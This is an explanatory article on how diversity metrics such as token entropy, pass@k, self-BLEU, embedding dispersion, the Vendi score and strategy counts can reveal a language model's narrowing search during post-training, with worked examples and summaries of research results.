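# Diversity metrics over sampled plans and reasoning traces as signs of a narrowed search

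## Sampling a model and what a narrower search means

Diversity metrics measure how much a language model's outputs differ when it answers the same prompt many times. Researchers compute them over final answers, over the plans a model writes before it starts a task, and over reasoning traces, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before an answer. If a metric falls during training, the model may be trying fewer ways of solving a problem, but it may also just be making fewer mistakes or writing up the same range of solutions in a more uniform style. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how sampling works and how training changes it.

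### From probabilities to samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Software produces an answer by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Two runs on the same prompt give two samples. They may start with the same text until the runs draw different tokens, and each run then continues from its own text.

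Two settings reshape the probabilities before each draw. One is temperature, written t, which raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 they become roughly 0.79, 0.20, 0.014 and 0.001, so the most likely token gains probability and the others lose it. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution.

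Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together had enough probability that sampling from them could make a text incoherent. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling removes only the fourth token in the example. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5, only two tokens remain.

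A diversity score therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings. The best settings depend on the purpose. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their code-writing models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt, and at 0.8 when one success in 100 attempts was enough. Later studies also vary in their settings. Some sample at 0.6 with top-p of 0.95 and others at 1.0 with no truncation, so their scores are not directly comparable.

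### What varies between samples

Final answers are the easiest thing to compare and the least informative. If three pens cost £2, one trace might find the cost of twelve by dividing twelve by three and doubling the result, while another might work out the price of one pen and multiply by twelve. Both reach £8, so comparing their answers misses the difference in strategy. Traces that share a strategy can also give different answers if some contain arithmetic slips.

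In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) drew 100 traces for each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They computed the share of distinct answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the average similarity of whole traces. The sequence of operations comes closest to a strategy, but it is available only because these problems reduce to short chains of arithmetic. Diversity can also be measured over plans, which are short and which an overseer can read before the model acts, though the model may not follow its plan in later steps.

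Alternatives can appear across samples or inside a single trace. Suppose a user asks a model how to speed up a slow database query, and each of a hundred traces considers the same three options, an index, a cache and a rewritten query, before choosing the index. Metrics that compare samples with one another, such as word overlap or distances between embeddings, would register almost no diversity, although each trace considers three options. Another model might commit to a single approach in the first line of each trace and yet use eight approaches over the hundred. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that sample many separate traces from its own method, which trains for shifts of perspective within one trace.

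### The stages of training

After pretraining on a large body of text, developers usually put a model through some or all of three further stages.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, which people or a stronger model have written. When the examples come from a stronger model, researchers speak of distillation.
- Preference optimisation works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to predict rewards.
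- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own attempts, checks each final answer automatically, and makes successful attempts more likely. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at one prompt, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the group average.

Any of these stages can reduce diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Diversity fell most during SFT in the version that imitated only two teacher models, and during DPO in a version trained on a broader mix of sources. So the training data mattered as well as the method, and a team that starts measuring only when reinforcement learning begins may miss most of the change.

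### Token entropy

The signal that developers most often watch during training is token entropy. At each position in a trace, it measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the next token:

h = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one of them has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Training software averages this value over the positions in the sampled traces. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

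*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that average entropy fell sharply early in every run without a countermeasure, and that performance then plateaued. The paper's fitted relation between performance R and entropy H, R = −a·e^H + b, implies that performance rises as entropy falls and stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

Later results suggest that gains in accuracy don't always require a loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held entropy near its starting level throughout training, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising. Entropy correlated strongly with variety of wording in their runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on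 a test of instruction following.

Even as a measure of variety, average token entropy mixes successful traces with failed ones, and changes of strategy with rewordings, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. When they compared successful and failed traces on the same questions, the failed traces had higher token entropy in all twelve models, clearly so in ten. A model that fails less often can therefore show lower average entropy without having lost any strategies. High entropy isn't reassuring either, because a model can maintain it by varying plausible tokens that lead to wrong reasoning, as Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Diversity*.

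### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@1 is thus ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 credits a model with a problem if any of a hundred attempts succeeds. Drawing exactly k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

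where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct sample. Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed accuracy of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low. Their own formula has conditions too, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k.

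Pass@k at large k is only indirectly linked to diversity, though many papers treat it as a measure of exploration. Dang and colleagues write pass@k for a single problem as 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, where ρ is the chance that one sample is correct, so for a given k it depends only on ρ. Two models that each solve a problem 20% of the time both have a pass@10 of 0.89, even if one always uses the same error-prone method and the other uses five different methods.

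Averages over many problems are slightly more informative. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass@1 is 0.5 and its average pass@10 is above 0.99. If it always solves the first and never the second, both averages are 0.5. So when average pass@1 rises and average pass@k falls, success has become more uneven across problems, with the model now solving some almost every time and others almost never. A loss of strategies is one possible cause.

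Pass@k can also stay nearly the same while a model's correct solutions become less varied in strategy. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Its pass@64 on a set of competition problems barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.0%, but the effective number of distinct valid strategies among its correct solutions fell to 94.2% of the starting value. This is a small loss, measured in a single training run.

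### The reports of 2025

The current concern about narrowing dates from 2025, when several groups found pass@1 and pass@k moving in opposite directions. When Dang and colleagues used SFT to train small models on mathematics problems, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k peaked early and then declined. Answers, operation sequences and whole traces became less varied. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the same group, reports that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

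*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case against RLVR. It compares base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Within a single training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

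To check whether the untrained model had guessed its way to correct answers, Yue and colleagues read its traces for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems. To test whether low entropy fully explained the trained model's lower pass@k, they raised its temperature until its output entropy matched the untrained model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's.

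Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, took 256 samples per problem and grouped similar traces. Reinforcement learning reduced the numbers of both distinct wrong traces and distinct correct ones. SFT on a stronger model's traces increased the number of distinct correct traces, the opposite of what Dang and colleagues saw. The most likely reason is that a small model learns less that is new from ten passes over rephrased textbook questions than from a stronger model's long traces. However, the grouping relied on overlapping strings of characters, so some of the extra traces may be new wordings of old strategies.

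RLVR does not always lower pass@k. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks from 68.4% to 74.4%. On coding and instruction following, which the training had not covered, it lowered average pass@64 from 55.3% to 53.2%. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked pass@128 through GRPO training and saw no steady rise. Narrowing is thus a common but not universal result of this kind of training, and all of these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

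### What an overseer would lose

A narrower search most directly reduces the benefit of trying again. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of its coding problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, but extra samples add little if they all follow the same route. Agreement between samples is also weaker evidence, since it may show only that one route dominates. An overseer who asks for ten proposals and gets the same one ten times has nothing to compare it with and is less likely to notice that a safer option exists.

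A narrower search also harms later training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that learning efficiency and sample diversity both decline once a model reaches a low-entropy state. Of two preliminary runs, the one with the stronger entropy bonus had better test performance.

The harm from a narrower search can compound in agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. *Long-MDR* (2026) concerns research agents whose runs last 75 or more rounds of tool use. In runs this long, an early choice made with little variation can determine which source the agent trusts and which lines of inquiry it can still reach.

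### The monitoring argument

Suppose a team saves checkpoints of its model during training, samples each one on the same set of prompts, and finds that a diversity metric has fallen well below its value at an earlier reference checkpoint. The team needs five premises to conclude that the model's search has narrowed harmfully.

1. The metric tracks strategy. If it responds mainly to wording, it can fall when only the style has changed, and hold steady while strategies vanish. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) observes that each existing metric defines difference through its own representation of the text, which leaves its match with human judgement open.
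2. The samples represent the model's distribution, given the difficulty of the task. A strategy that turns up once in fifty samples will be absent from a batch of ten about 82% of the time. An easy problem may also have only one sensible solution.
3. The fall is more than error removal, the loss of variety that comes from making fewer mistakes. In the Olmo 3 experiments, error removal explained nearly all of the narrowing on some tasks, while on others most of it occurred among correct outputs.
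4. Strategies missing from the samples are no longer available to the model. This can fail even with very large samples: in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), prompting a model for alternatives at selected reasoning steps solved some problems that 1,024 complete traces had missed.
5. The metric stays informative while training continues. If developers reward a model for a high score, or select checkpoints by it, the score may rise through varied phrasing alone, and its earlier relation to strategy may no longer hold.

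## Self-BLEU and embedding dispersion

The premise of the monitoring argument is that the metric tracks strategy. Whether it does depends on what the metric compares. The oldest diversity metrics compare sequences of words. Later ones compare vectors computed from the text, and a few use a classifier to decide whether one text implies another.

### Overlapping word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a run of two is a bigram. The simplest diversity metric, distinct-n, pools all the samples and computes

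distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-n comes from research on chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to stop dialogue models from answering almost everything with "I don't know". They counted the distinct words and bigrams in the responses and divided each count by the total number of words. (Later papers divide by the number of n-grams, which makes little difference for long texts.) Their best method for choosing responses raised the bigram score on Twitter conversations from 0.107 to 0.270. They also ran into the metric's main weakness, which is that wording can become more varied without the meaning changing. When they added another diversity technique, responses such as "I haven't a clue" replaced "I don't know".

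Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed self-BLEU in *Texygen* to test for mode collapse in text generators, which often produced one sentence, or a few very similar ones, over and over. BLEU is a machine translation score that measures how many of a translation's n-grams (sequences of n words) also occur in a set of reference translations. Self-BLEU computes this score for each generated text, using all the others as references, and averages the results. The common version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, and penalises texts shorter than the references. Since a high self-BLEU means low diversity, some papers report one minus self-BLEU instead.

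Three one-line solutions to the earlier pen problem (three cost £2, so what do twelve cost?) show what these metrics pick up:

- A: divide twelve by three then multiply by two
- B: twelve pens make four packs at two pounds each
- C: divide two by three then multiply by twelve

A and B share a strategy, because both count groups of three pens, while C works out the price of one pen. A simpler substitute for BLEU is the share of a line's bigrams that also occur in another line. A has seven bigrams, and four of them ("by three", "three then", "then multiply", "multiply by") also occur in C. A scores 4/7, or 0.57, and so does C. None of B's eight bigrams occurs in A or C, so B scores zero. The average is 0.38, and the full BLEU-4 calculation gives 0.39. Of the 22 bigrams, 18 are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.82.

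Lines A and B use the same strategy but share no bigrams, so both metrics give them the best possible diversity score. Lines A and C use different strategies, but their overlap is 0.57 and their distinct-2 is only 0.71. Both metrics therefore score the pair with one strategy as more diverse than the pair with two. The example is contrived, but mathematical writing is full of stock phrases that fit many methods, and an n-gram metric gives the words that identify the method no more weight than any others.

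The scores also depend on settings that papers do not always report. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of six generators, self-BLEU ranged from 0.916 to 0.966 with sequences of up to two words, and from 0.408 to 0.780 with sequences of up to five. The number of samples also matters, because each extra sample is another reference in which a sequence might occur. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) used 1,000 sentences and noted that the original paper did not make clear how many it used.

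### Length and random text

Long texts repeat more of their words, so distinct-n falls with length. A generator that picks every word at random from a vocabulary of 5,000 has an expected distinct-1 of 0.99 for a text of 100 words, 0.82 for 2,000 words and 0.43 for 10,000 words. If a model's traces grow longer during training, distinct-n may drop for that reason alone. Longer traces also tend to raise self-BLEU, which makes them look less diverse, because they supply more n-grams to match.

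*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. It divides the number of different words by the number that a random generator would be expected to produce in a text of the same length. With N different words among C words in total, and a vocabulary of V words,

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

One random draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The bracket is therefore the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different words. The imaginary generator has an EAD of about 1 at every length. On real dialogue and social-media text, distinct-n fell roughly linearly as responses got longer, while EAD stayed steady. EAD can exceed 1, so it is not a proportion. With a vocabulary of 5,000, a 2,000-word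 text with no repeated words would score 1.21.

Correcting self-BLEU for length does not stop it from rewarding noise. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that a model producing random words gets a perfect self-BLEU score. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million bigrams, so two random texts of 1,000 words will usually have none in common. BLEU takes a geometric mean over sequence lengths, so the score is zero if any length has no match, unless the software smooths the zeros. A developer could therefore improve the score by raising the temperature until the traces became gibberish.

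*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, He and colleagues, 2020) plots self-BLEU against a quality score for many sampling settings. Top-p sampling, lower temperatures and top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, all gave about the same curve, so their quality was about equal at equal diversity. With reasoning traces, a check of the final answer can serve as the quality score.

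### Embedding dispersion

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding dispersion is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of samples. For n samples with vectors e₁ … eₙ,

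D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

If the cosine were 0.9 for A and B and 0.6 for the other two pairs of pen solutions, the average would be 0.7 and D would be 0.3. An embedding model that gave these values would correct the n-gram metrics' mistake by treating the paraphrases A and B as close. How often real embedding models do this on reasoning traces has to be measured, and several choices in the calculation also affect the result.

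A team first has to decide whether to embed plans or full traces. A plan is short and mostly describes the method, while a full trace also includes arithmetic, checks and abandoned attempts, all of which affect its embedding.

The prompt can also distort the score. Suppose two traces have vectors of equal length at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If both are then embedded with the same prompt in front, and the prompt contributes a third vector of that length at right angles to the other two, the cosine rises to 0.5, although the traces have not changed. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, leave the prompt out when they score the novelty of traces from a model's internal activations. Deleting the prompt only partly solves the problem, because models often restate the question at the start of a trace. Final answers also distort the score,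 by making correct traces more similar and wrong ones less similar. If the answers stay in the text, D can fall as accuracy rises even when the reasoning is as varied as before.

Cosines also have no fixed scale across embedding models. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used a popular model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to build a dataset of near-duplicate instructions, which had an average cosine of about 0.5 with their originals, compared with about 0.1 for random instructions of the same category. A cosine of 0.5 is high on that scale, but traces that all discuss the same geometry problem may well exceed it whatever their methods, because they share a topic. A value of D therefore means little by itself, and only changes measured with the same embedding model are worth comparing.

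Length is also a problem for embeddings because all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores everything after the first 384 tokens by default, while Punjwani and Goldblum allow traces of up to 32,768. A team that overlooks this limit will compare only the traces' openings, which may do little more than restate the problem. Splitting each trace into pieces and averaging their vectors uses the whole text but discards the order of the steps. Ba and colleagues instead embed each step separately and keep the sequence.

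### The Vendi score

Because D is an average, it does not show how the samples group. Suppose 16 traces form two groups of eight, with a cosine of 1 between traces in the same group and 0 between traces in different groups. The average cosine is 7/15, so D is 0.53. D is also 0.53 for 16 traces that all have a cosine of 7/15 with one another, though no two of those traces are alike.

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2023, separates the two cases. Put the pairwise similarities into an n-by-n matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ of K/n measure how much of the set lies along each of n independent directions. They are never negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as proportions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

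Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two samples have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Between these extremes, the score is an effective number of dissimilar samples.

Take 16 traces with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair. A matrix of this kind, with similarity s off the diagonal, has one large eigenvalue and n − 1 small, equal ones:

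- large: (1 + 15 × 0.9)/16 = 0.906
- small: (1 − 0.9)/16 = 0.00625, fifteen times

The large eigenvalue contributes 0.089 to the entropy and the fifteen small ones together contribute 0.476. The sum is 0.565, and its exponential gives 1.76 effective traces for the 16 sampled. More than four-fifths of the entropy comes from the small eigenvalues, which reflect minor differences among nearly identical traces. If those differences are mostly in wording, changes in the score mostly reflect wording too.

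For the two clean groups of eight, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so the score is exactly 2. The 16 traces with pairwise cosines of 7/15 have the same D but score 7.7.

With real similarities, the "effective number" given by the Vendi score can rarely be read as a literal count. Suppose the two groups are less clearly separated, with similarities of 0.95 within a group and 0.85 between groups. The Vendi score is then 1.65, lower than the 1.76 for traces that form no groups. A team can widen the range of scores by passing the distances between vectors through a function that decreases quickly, as Ba and colleagues do, but the score then depends on how steep that function is.

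A related measure is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total, which is 0.91 in the first example and 0.5 for the two clean groups. A high share means most of the variation lies along one direction. The share is easy to track, but it ignores how the remainder is distributed, so it is also 0.5 for the 16 traces with cosines of 7/15.

In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a share to compare a training method that penalises a model's repeated errors with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely but successful tokens gain probability faster. Each vector contained the scores that the model's later layers gave to the first token of the final answer. Late in training, the largest eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix made up a smaller share of the total variance under the new method than under DAPO, so the vectors were spread more evenly across directions.

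Whether the reasoning was more varied depends on what such vectors capture. When the same researchers grouped wrong answers by these vectors, the grouping matched a language model's sorting of the errors for 61% of pairs, compared with 45% when every answer was put in one group. The vectors therefore reflect the type of error only loosely.

### Entailment and semantic entropy

Entailment-based diversity compares samples by what they imply rather than by how similar they are. It applies a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to pairs of samples. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A set counts as more diverse when more pairs contradict each other and fewer entail each other.

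Semantic entropy uses the same kind of judgement to form groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, and the metric is the entropy of the groups' shares p(g) of the samples:

SE = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

If 16 answers fall into groups of 12, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is 0.70. Its exponential is about 2.0, which is also the Vendi score of a matrix with similarity 1 inside these groups and 0 across them. Semantic entropy is thus the logarithm of the Vendi score in the special case where a classifier sets every similarity to 0 or 1. Researchers developed it to detect when a model's answer is uncertain, so it makes sense to count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer.

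Semantic entropy over final answers can't detect differences among reasoning traces that reach the same answer, because it is zero whenever the answers agree. Applying the entailment classifier to whole traces may not help much. Two valid derivations of one result support the same conclusion, so the classifier may find that each entails the other.

Contradictions have the opposite problem, because they arise mainly between different answers. If accuracy on a problem rises from 50% to 90%, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer falls from 50% to 18%. Entailment-based diversity will usually fall too, even if no correct strategy has disappeared.

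### Training problems and unseen problems

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems for 200 steps, once with GRPO and once with DAPO. At each checkpoint they sampled 32 traces for each of 300 training problems and computed EAD, entailment-based diversity and embedding dispersion. All three fell steadily in both runs, even though DAPO is designed to encourage exploration.

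To find out what the traces had come to share, the team looked for three-word sequences that occurred in at least half of a problem's traces. Some restated the problem and some were stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". Others were steps of algebra or logic, and this group grew fastest. The team then made the same count on problems that the model had not trained on:

| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
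|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated logic sequences, training problems | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Repeated logic sequences, unseen problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

The counts were almost equal at step 50 but differed by 34% at step 200. When the team grouped traces by the sequences they shared, 45% of training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of unseen problems. The narrowing also appeared on unseen problems, but it was stronger on training problems. A team that measures diversity only on its training prompts will overestimate the loss of diversity on other prompts.

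Zhang and colleagues built a detector that uses only a model's samples to estimate whether the model was trained on a given problem. It takes 32 traces for the problem and computes the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It then finds each trace's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the problem was in the training set.

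Across eight models, the detector scored a training problem as more suspicious than an unseen one in 70% of comparisons. Chance is 50%, and the best rival method reached 60%. Rewording the training problems had little effect, lowering the figure from 72% to 71% on one 32-billion-parameter model. On another model, the figure was 80% for mathematics and 69% for code.

Some of this gap may come from problem difficulty. For the four publicly released models, the unseen problems came largely from hard competitions, and hard problems tend to produce more varied failures. The effect remains in the four controlled cases, where the researchers trained the models themselves and generated comparable unseen problems, but the average was 68% instead of 72%.

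It is less clear that the model lost strategies. Unlike the Olmo 3 experiments, the diversity scores cover correct and wrong traces together, so they do not separate error removal from narrowing among correct traces. Shared algebra is also ambiguous, because once a model reliably sets up the right equation, many traces will contain the same symbols whether they use one strategy or several that include that equation.

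### When the metrics disagree

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, all the metrics fell together, so it is hard to tell what each one adds. Punjwani and Goldblum report a case in which the metrics diverged. Their method trains separate "explorer" models with a bonus for unusual correct traces. It then trains a student model on a selection of those traces and applies ordinary RLVR to the student. One version runs this sequence once, and another repeats it over several rounds.

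The researchers measured diversity on AIME 2024 problems, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The repeated version's wording was more uniform than the single version's, with a distinct-4 of 0.339 against 0.357. But its traces formed more groups by approach (0.143 per sample against 0.120), according to an embedding model that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise approaches. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was also higher, at 51.8% against 48.9%. Anyone monitoring only n-grams would have concluded that the model's search had narrowed, although its range of approaches had apparently grown.

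Token entropy was no more reliable in this experiment. When the researchers ran plain DAPO for four times as many steps, entropy rose from 0.251 to 0.265, while the number of groups per sample fell from 0.096 to 0.091. Both changes are small and come from one small model.

### A controlled loss of variety

In all these experiments the true number of strategies is unknown. Ba and colleagues addressed this by removing variety themselves. They took 90 problems, nearly all of olympiad level, each with two traces by different models that both reached the correct answer. They then replaced a growing share of the second trace's steps with paraphrases of the matching steps in the first. GPT-5.6 wrote the paraphrases and checked that the mathematics was equivalent. The traces start as independent solutions, and once every step is replaced, the second is a rewording of the first. A metric that tracks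 strategy should fall as more steps are replaced, even though the wording of the two traces still differs at the end.

The purpose of the test was to evaluate PLDiv, the researchers' own metric, which describes the shape of a set of points. Link every pair of points that are closer than some threshold, and let the threshold grow from zero. Separate points merge into clusters, while loops form and later fill in. Each of these features appears at one threshold, b, and disappears at a higher one, d. The score is

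PLDiv = ¼ · Σ (d − b)²

with separate versions for clusters and for loops. Squaring gives most of the weight to features that last. A loop that exists from threshold 1 to threshold 3 adds 1 to the score, and a loop that lasts only from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.06. Two solutions to one problem form a loop naturally, because they start from the same question, separate, and meet again at the answer. The more their intermediate steps differ, the longer the loop lasts.

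The table gives each metric's average change from no replacement to full replacement, and the number of problems on which the metric moved in that direction. It also gives how well each metric predicted the replaced share on problems held out from the fit (R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no predictive value).

| Metric | Average change | Problems in line with the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
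| distinct-1 | +0.5% | 52 of 90 | 0.00 |
| distinct-2 | −6.3% | 53 of 90 | 0.05 |
| 1 − self-BLEU | −17.9% | 66 of 90 | 0.11 |
| Vendi score | −4.2% | 88 of 90 | 0.32 |
| PLDiv, clusters | −9.0% | 85 of 90 | 0.21 |
| PLDiv, loops | −59.5% | 86 of 90 | 0.56 |

Distinct-1 and distinct-2 did little better than chance. One minus self-BLEU fell on average about four times as much as the Vendi score, but it failed to fall on 24 problems, compared with only two for the Vendi score. The size of a drop is therefore a poor basis for comparing metrics, and an alarm set at, say, a 10% fall would mean something different for each. The Vendi score fell reliably, but by so little that ordinary variation between batches of samples could hide the change.

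PLDiv's loop version did best, but the test suits it unusually well because the researchers arranged the steps of each pair of traces as two chains with common endpoints, so every problem contained a loop from the start. It is also unclear how much the traces in each pair differed in strategy to begin with, since two models can solve a problem by the same method. The test shows that metrics based on meaning track the replacement of steps better than n-gram metrics do, but not how they behave on dozens of traces from one model.

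Unlike the Vendi score, PLDiv also gives no weight to exact copies, which matters when there are many samples. Suppose 16 traces use two strategies, and all traces with the same strategy are identical. If one strategy shrinks from eight traces to one, the Vendi score falls from 2 to 1.26, but the cluster version of PLDiv doesn't change until the last trace of that strategy disappears from the samples.

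## Counting distinct strategies

Self-BLEU, embedding dispersion and the Vendi score estimate variety from how similar the texts are. Counting strategies is more direct. A person or a program groups the samples by strategy and counts the groups. A drop from five strategies to two is easier to interpret than a change in average cosine similarity. But the count depends on the rule for deciding when two solutions share a strategy, and research groups have written quite different rules.

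### One problem, four possible counts

Consider the task of finding the smallest x for which |5x − 1| = |3x + 2|. The equation holds at −1/8 and at 3/2, so the answer is −1/8. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use this problem to instruct a judge, a language model that decides which samples share a strategy. Here are four correct solutions:

- **Sign cases.** Two numbers with the same absolute value are either equal or opposite, so solve 5x − 1 = 3x + 2 and 5x − 1 = −(3x + 2).
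- **Intervals.** Split the number line at −2/3 and 1/5, where the two expressions change sign, and solve the equation on each piece.
- **Squaring and factorising.** Square both sides, simplify to 16x² − 22x − 3 = 0, and rewrite this as (8x + 1)(2x − 3) = 0.
- **Squaring and the formula.** Square both sides, and apply the quadratic formula to the result.

All four solutions remove the absolute values and solve what is left, so a very general rule counts one strategy. A rule that separates casework from squaring counts two. A rule that also separates casework by sign from casework by interval counts three, and one that also considers the method for solving the quadratic counts four. The count depends on the rule even when everyone agrees about what the model wrote.

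Whether a step matters also depends on the problem. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its idea of a strategy with x² − 5x + 6 = 0, treating factorising and the quadratic formula as different strategies. That is reasonable because solving the quadratic is the whole problem. In the absolute-value problem, the same choice arises only at the end, after squaring, the main step, has reduced the problem to a quadratic.

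### What researchers tell their judges

Hu and colleagues group solutions coarsely. Their judge must keep its criteria "strictly high-level" and separate two solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct. It must ignore differences in sub-steps and, in physics, the choice of coordinates. Their physics example has three groups of solutions: those using energy balance, Newton's second law, and Lagrangian mechanics.

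Orney and colleagues ask for a much finer sorting, in which two solutions belong together only if they share the overall method and the technique at every key step. Their instructions blur the line between method and step. They list "sign cases or squaring" as an example of a difference in steps, but the worked answer describes the two as different overall methods. The groups are the same either way under this rule, but they might differ under a coarse one.

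*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fine-grained rule for mathematics, counting two solutions as different if they diverge in a crucial intermediate step, even when they share a general approach.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the one decisive step that gives a solution its structure, and they define the strategies separately for each problem. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A short solution places the unused cube on top, so each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and the count is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. A longer solution splits the towers into three cases by the colour of the unused cube and adds 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 colourings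 of eight positions and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour. The researchers grouped this solution with the three-case one, but Orney and colleagues' rule would probably have separated them.

The same researchers drew finer distinctions between strategies on another problem, which asks for the smallest m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². One listed strategy takes a solution a for 17, tries a + 17k, and expands the fourth power to find k. Another applies Hensel's lemma, a theorem that packages this calculation, so the two differ mainly in whether the solver does the expansion or cites the result. Even careful human coding therefore does not keep the same level of detail across problems.

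The rules also differ on which samples count. Orney and colleagues ignore arithmetic slips, so a wrong answer can share a group with a right one. They put gibberish, bare guesses and solutions that run code in a separate group that they don't count, because otherwise each piece of nonsense could count as a new strategy. Yang and colleagues count only valid solutions, but they accept an algorithmic one that fills in a table by recursion.

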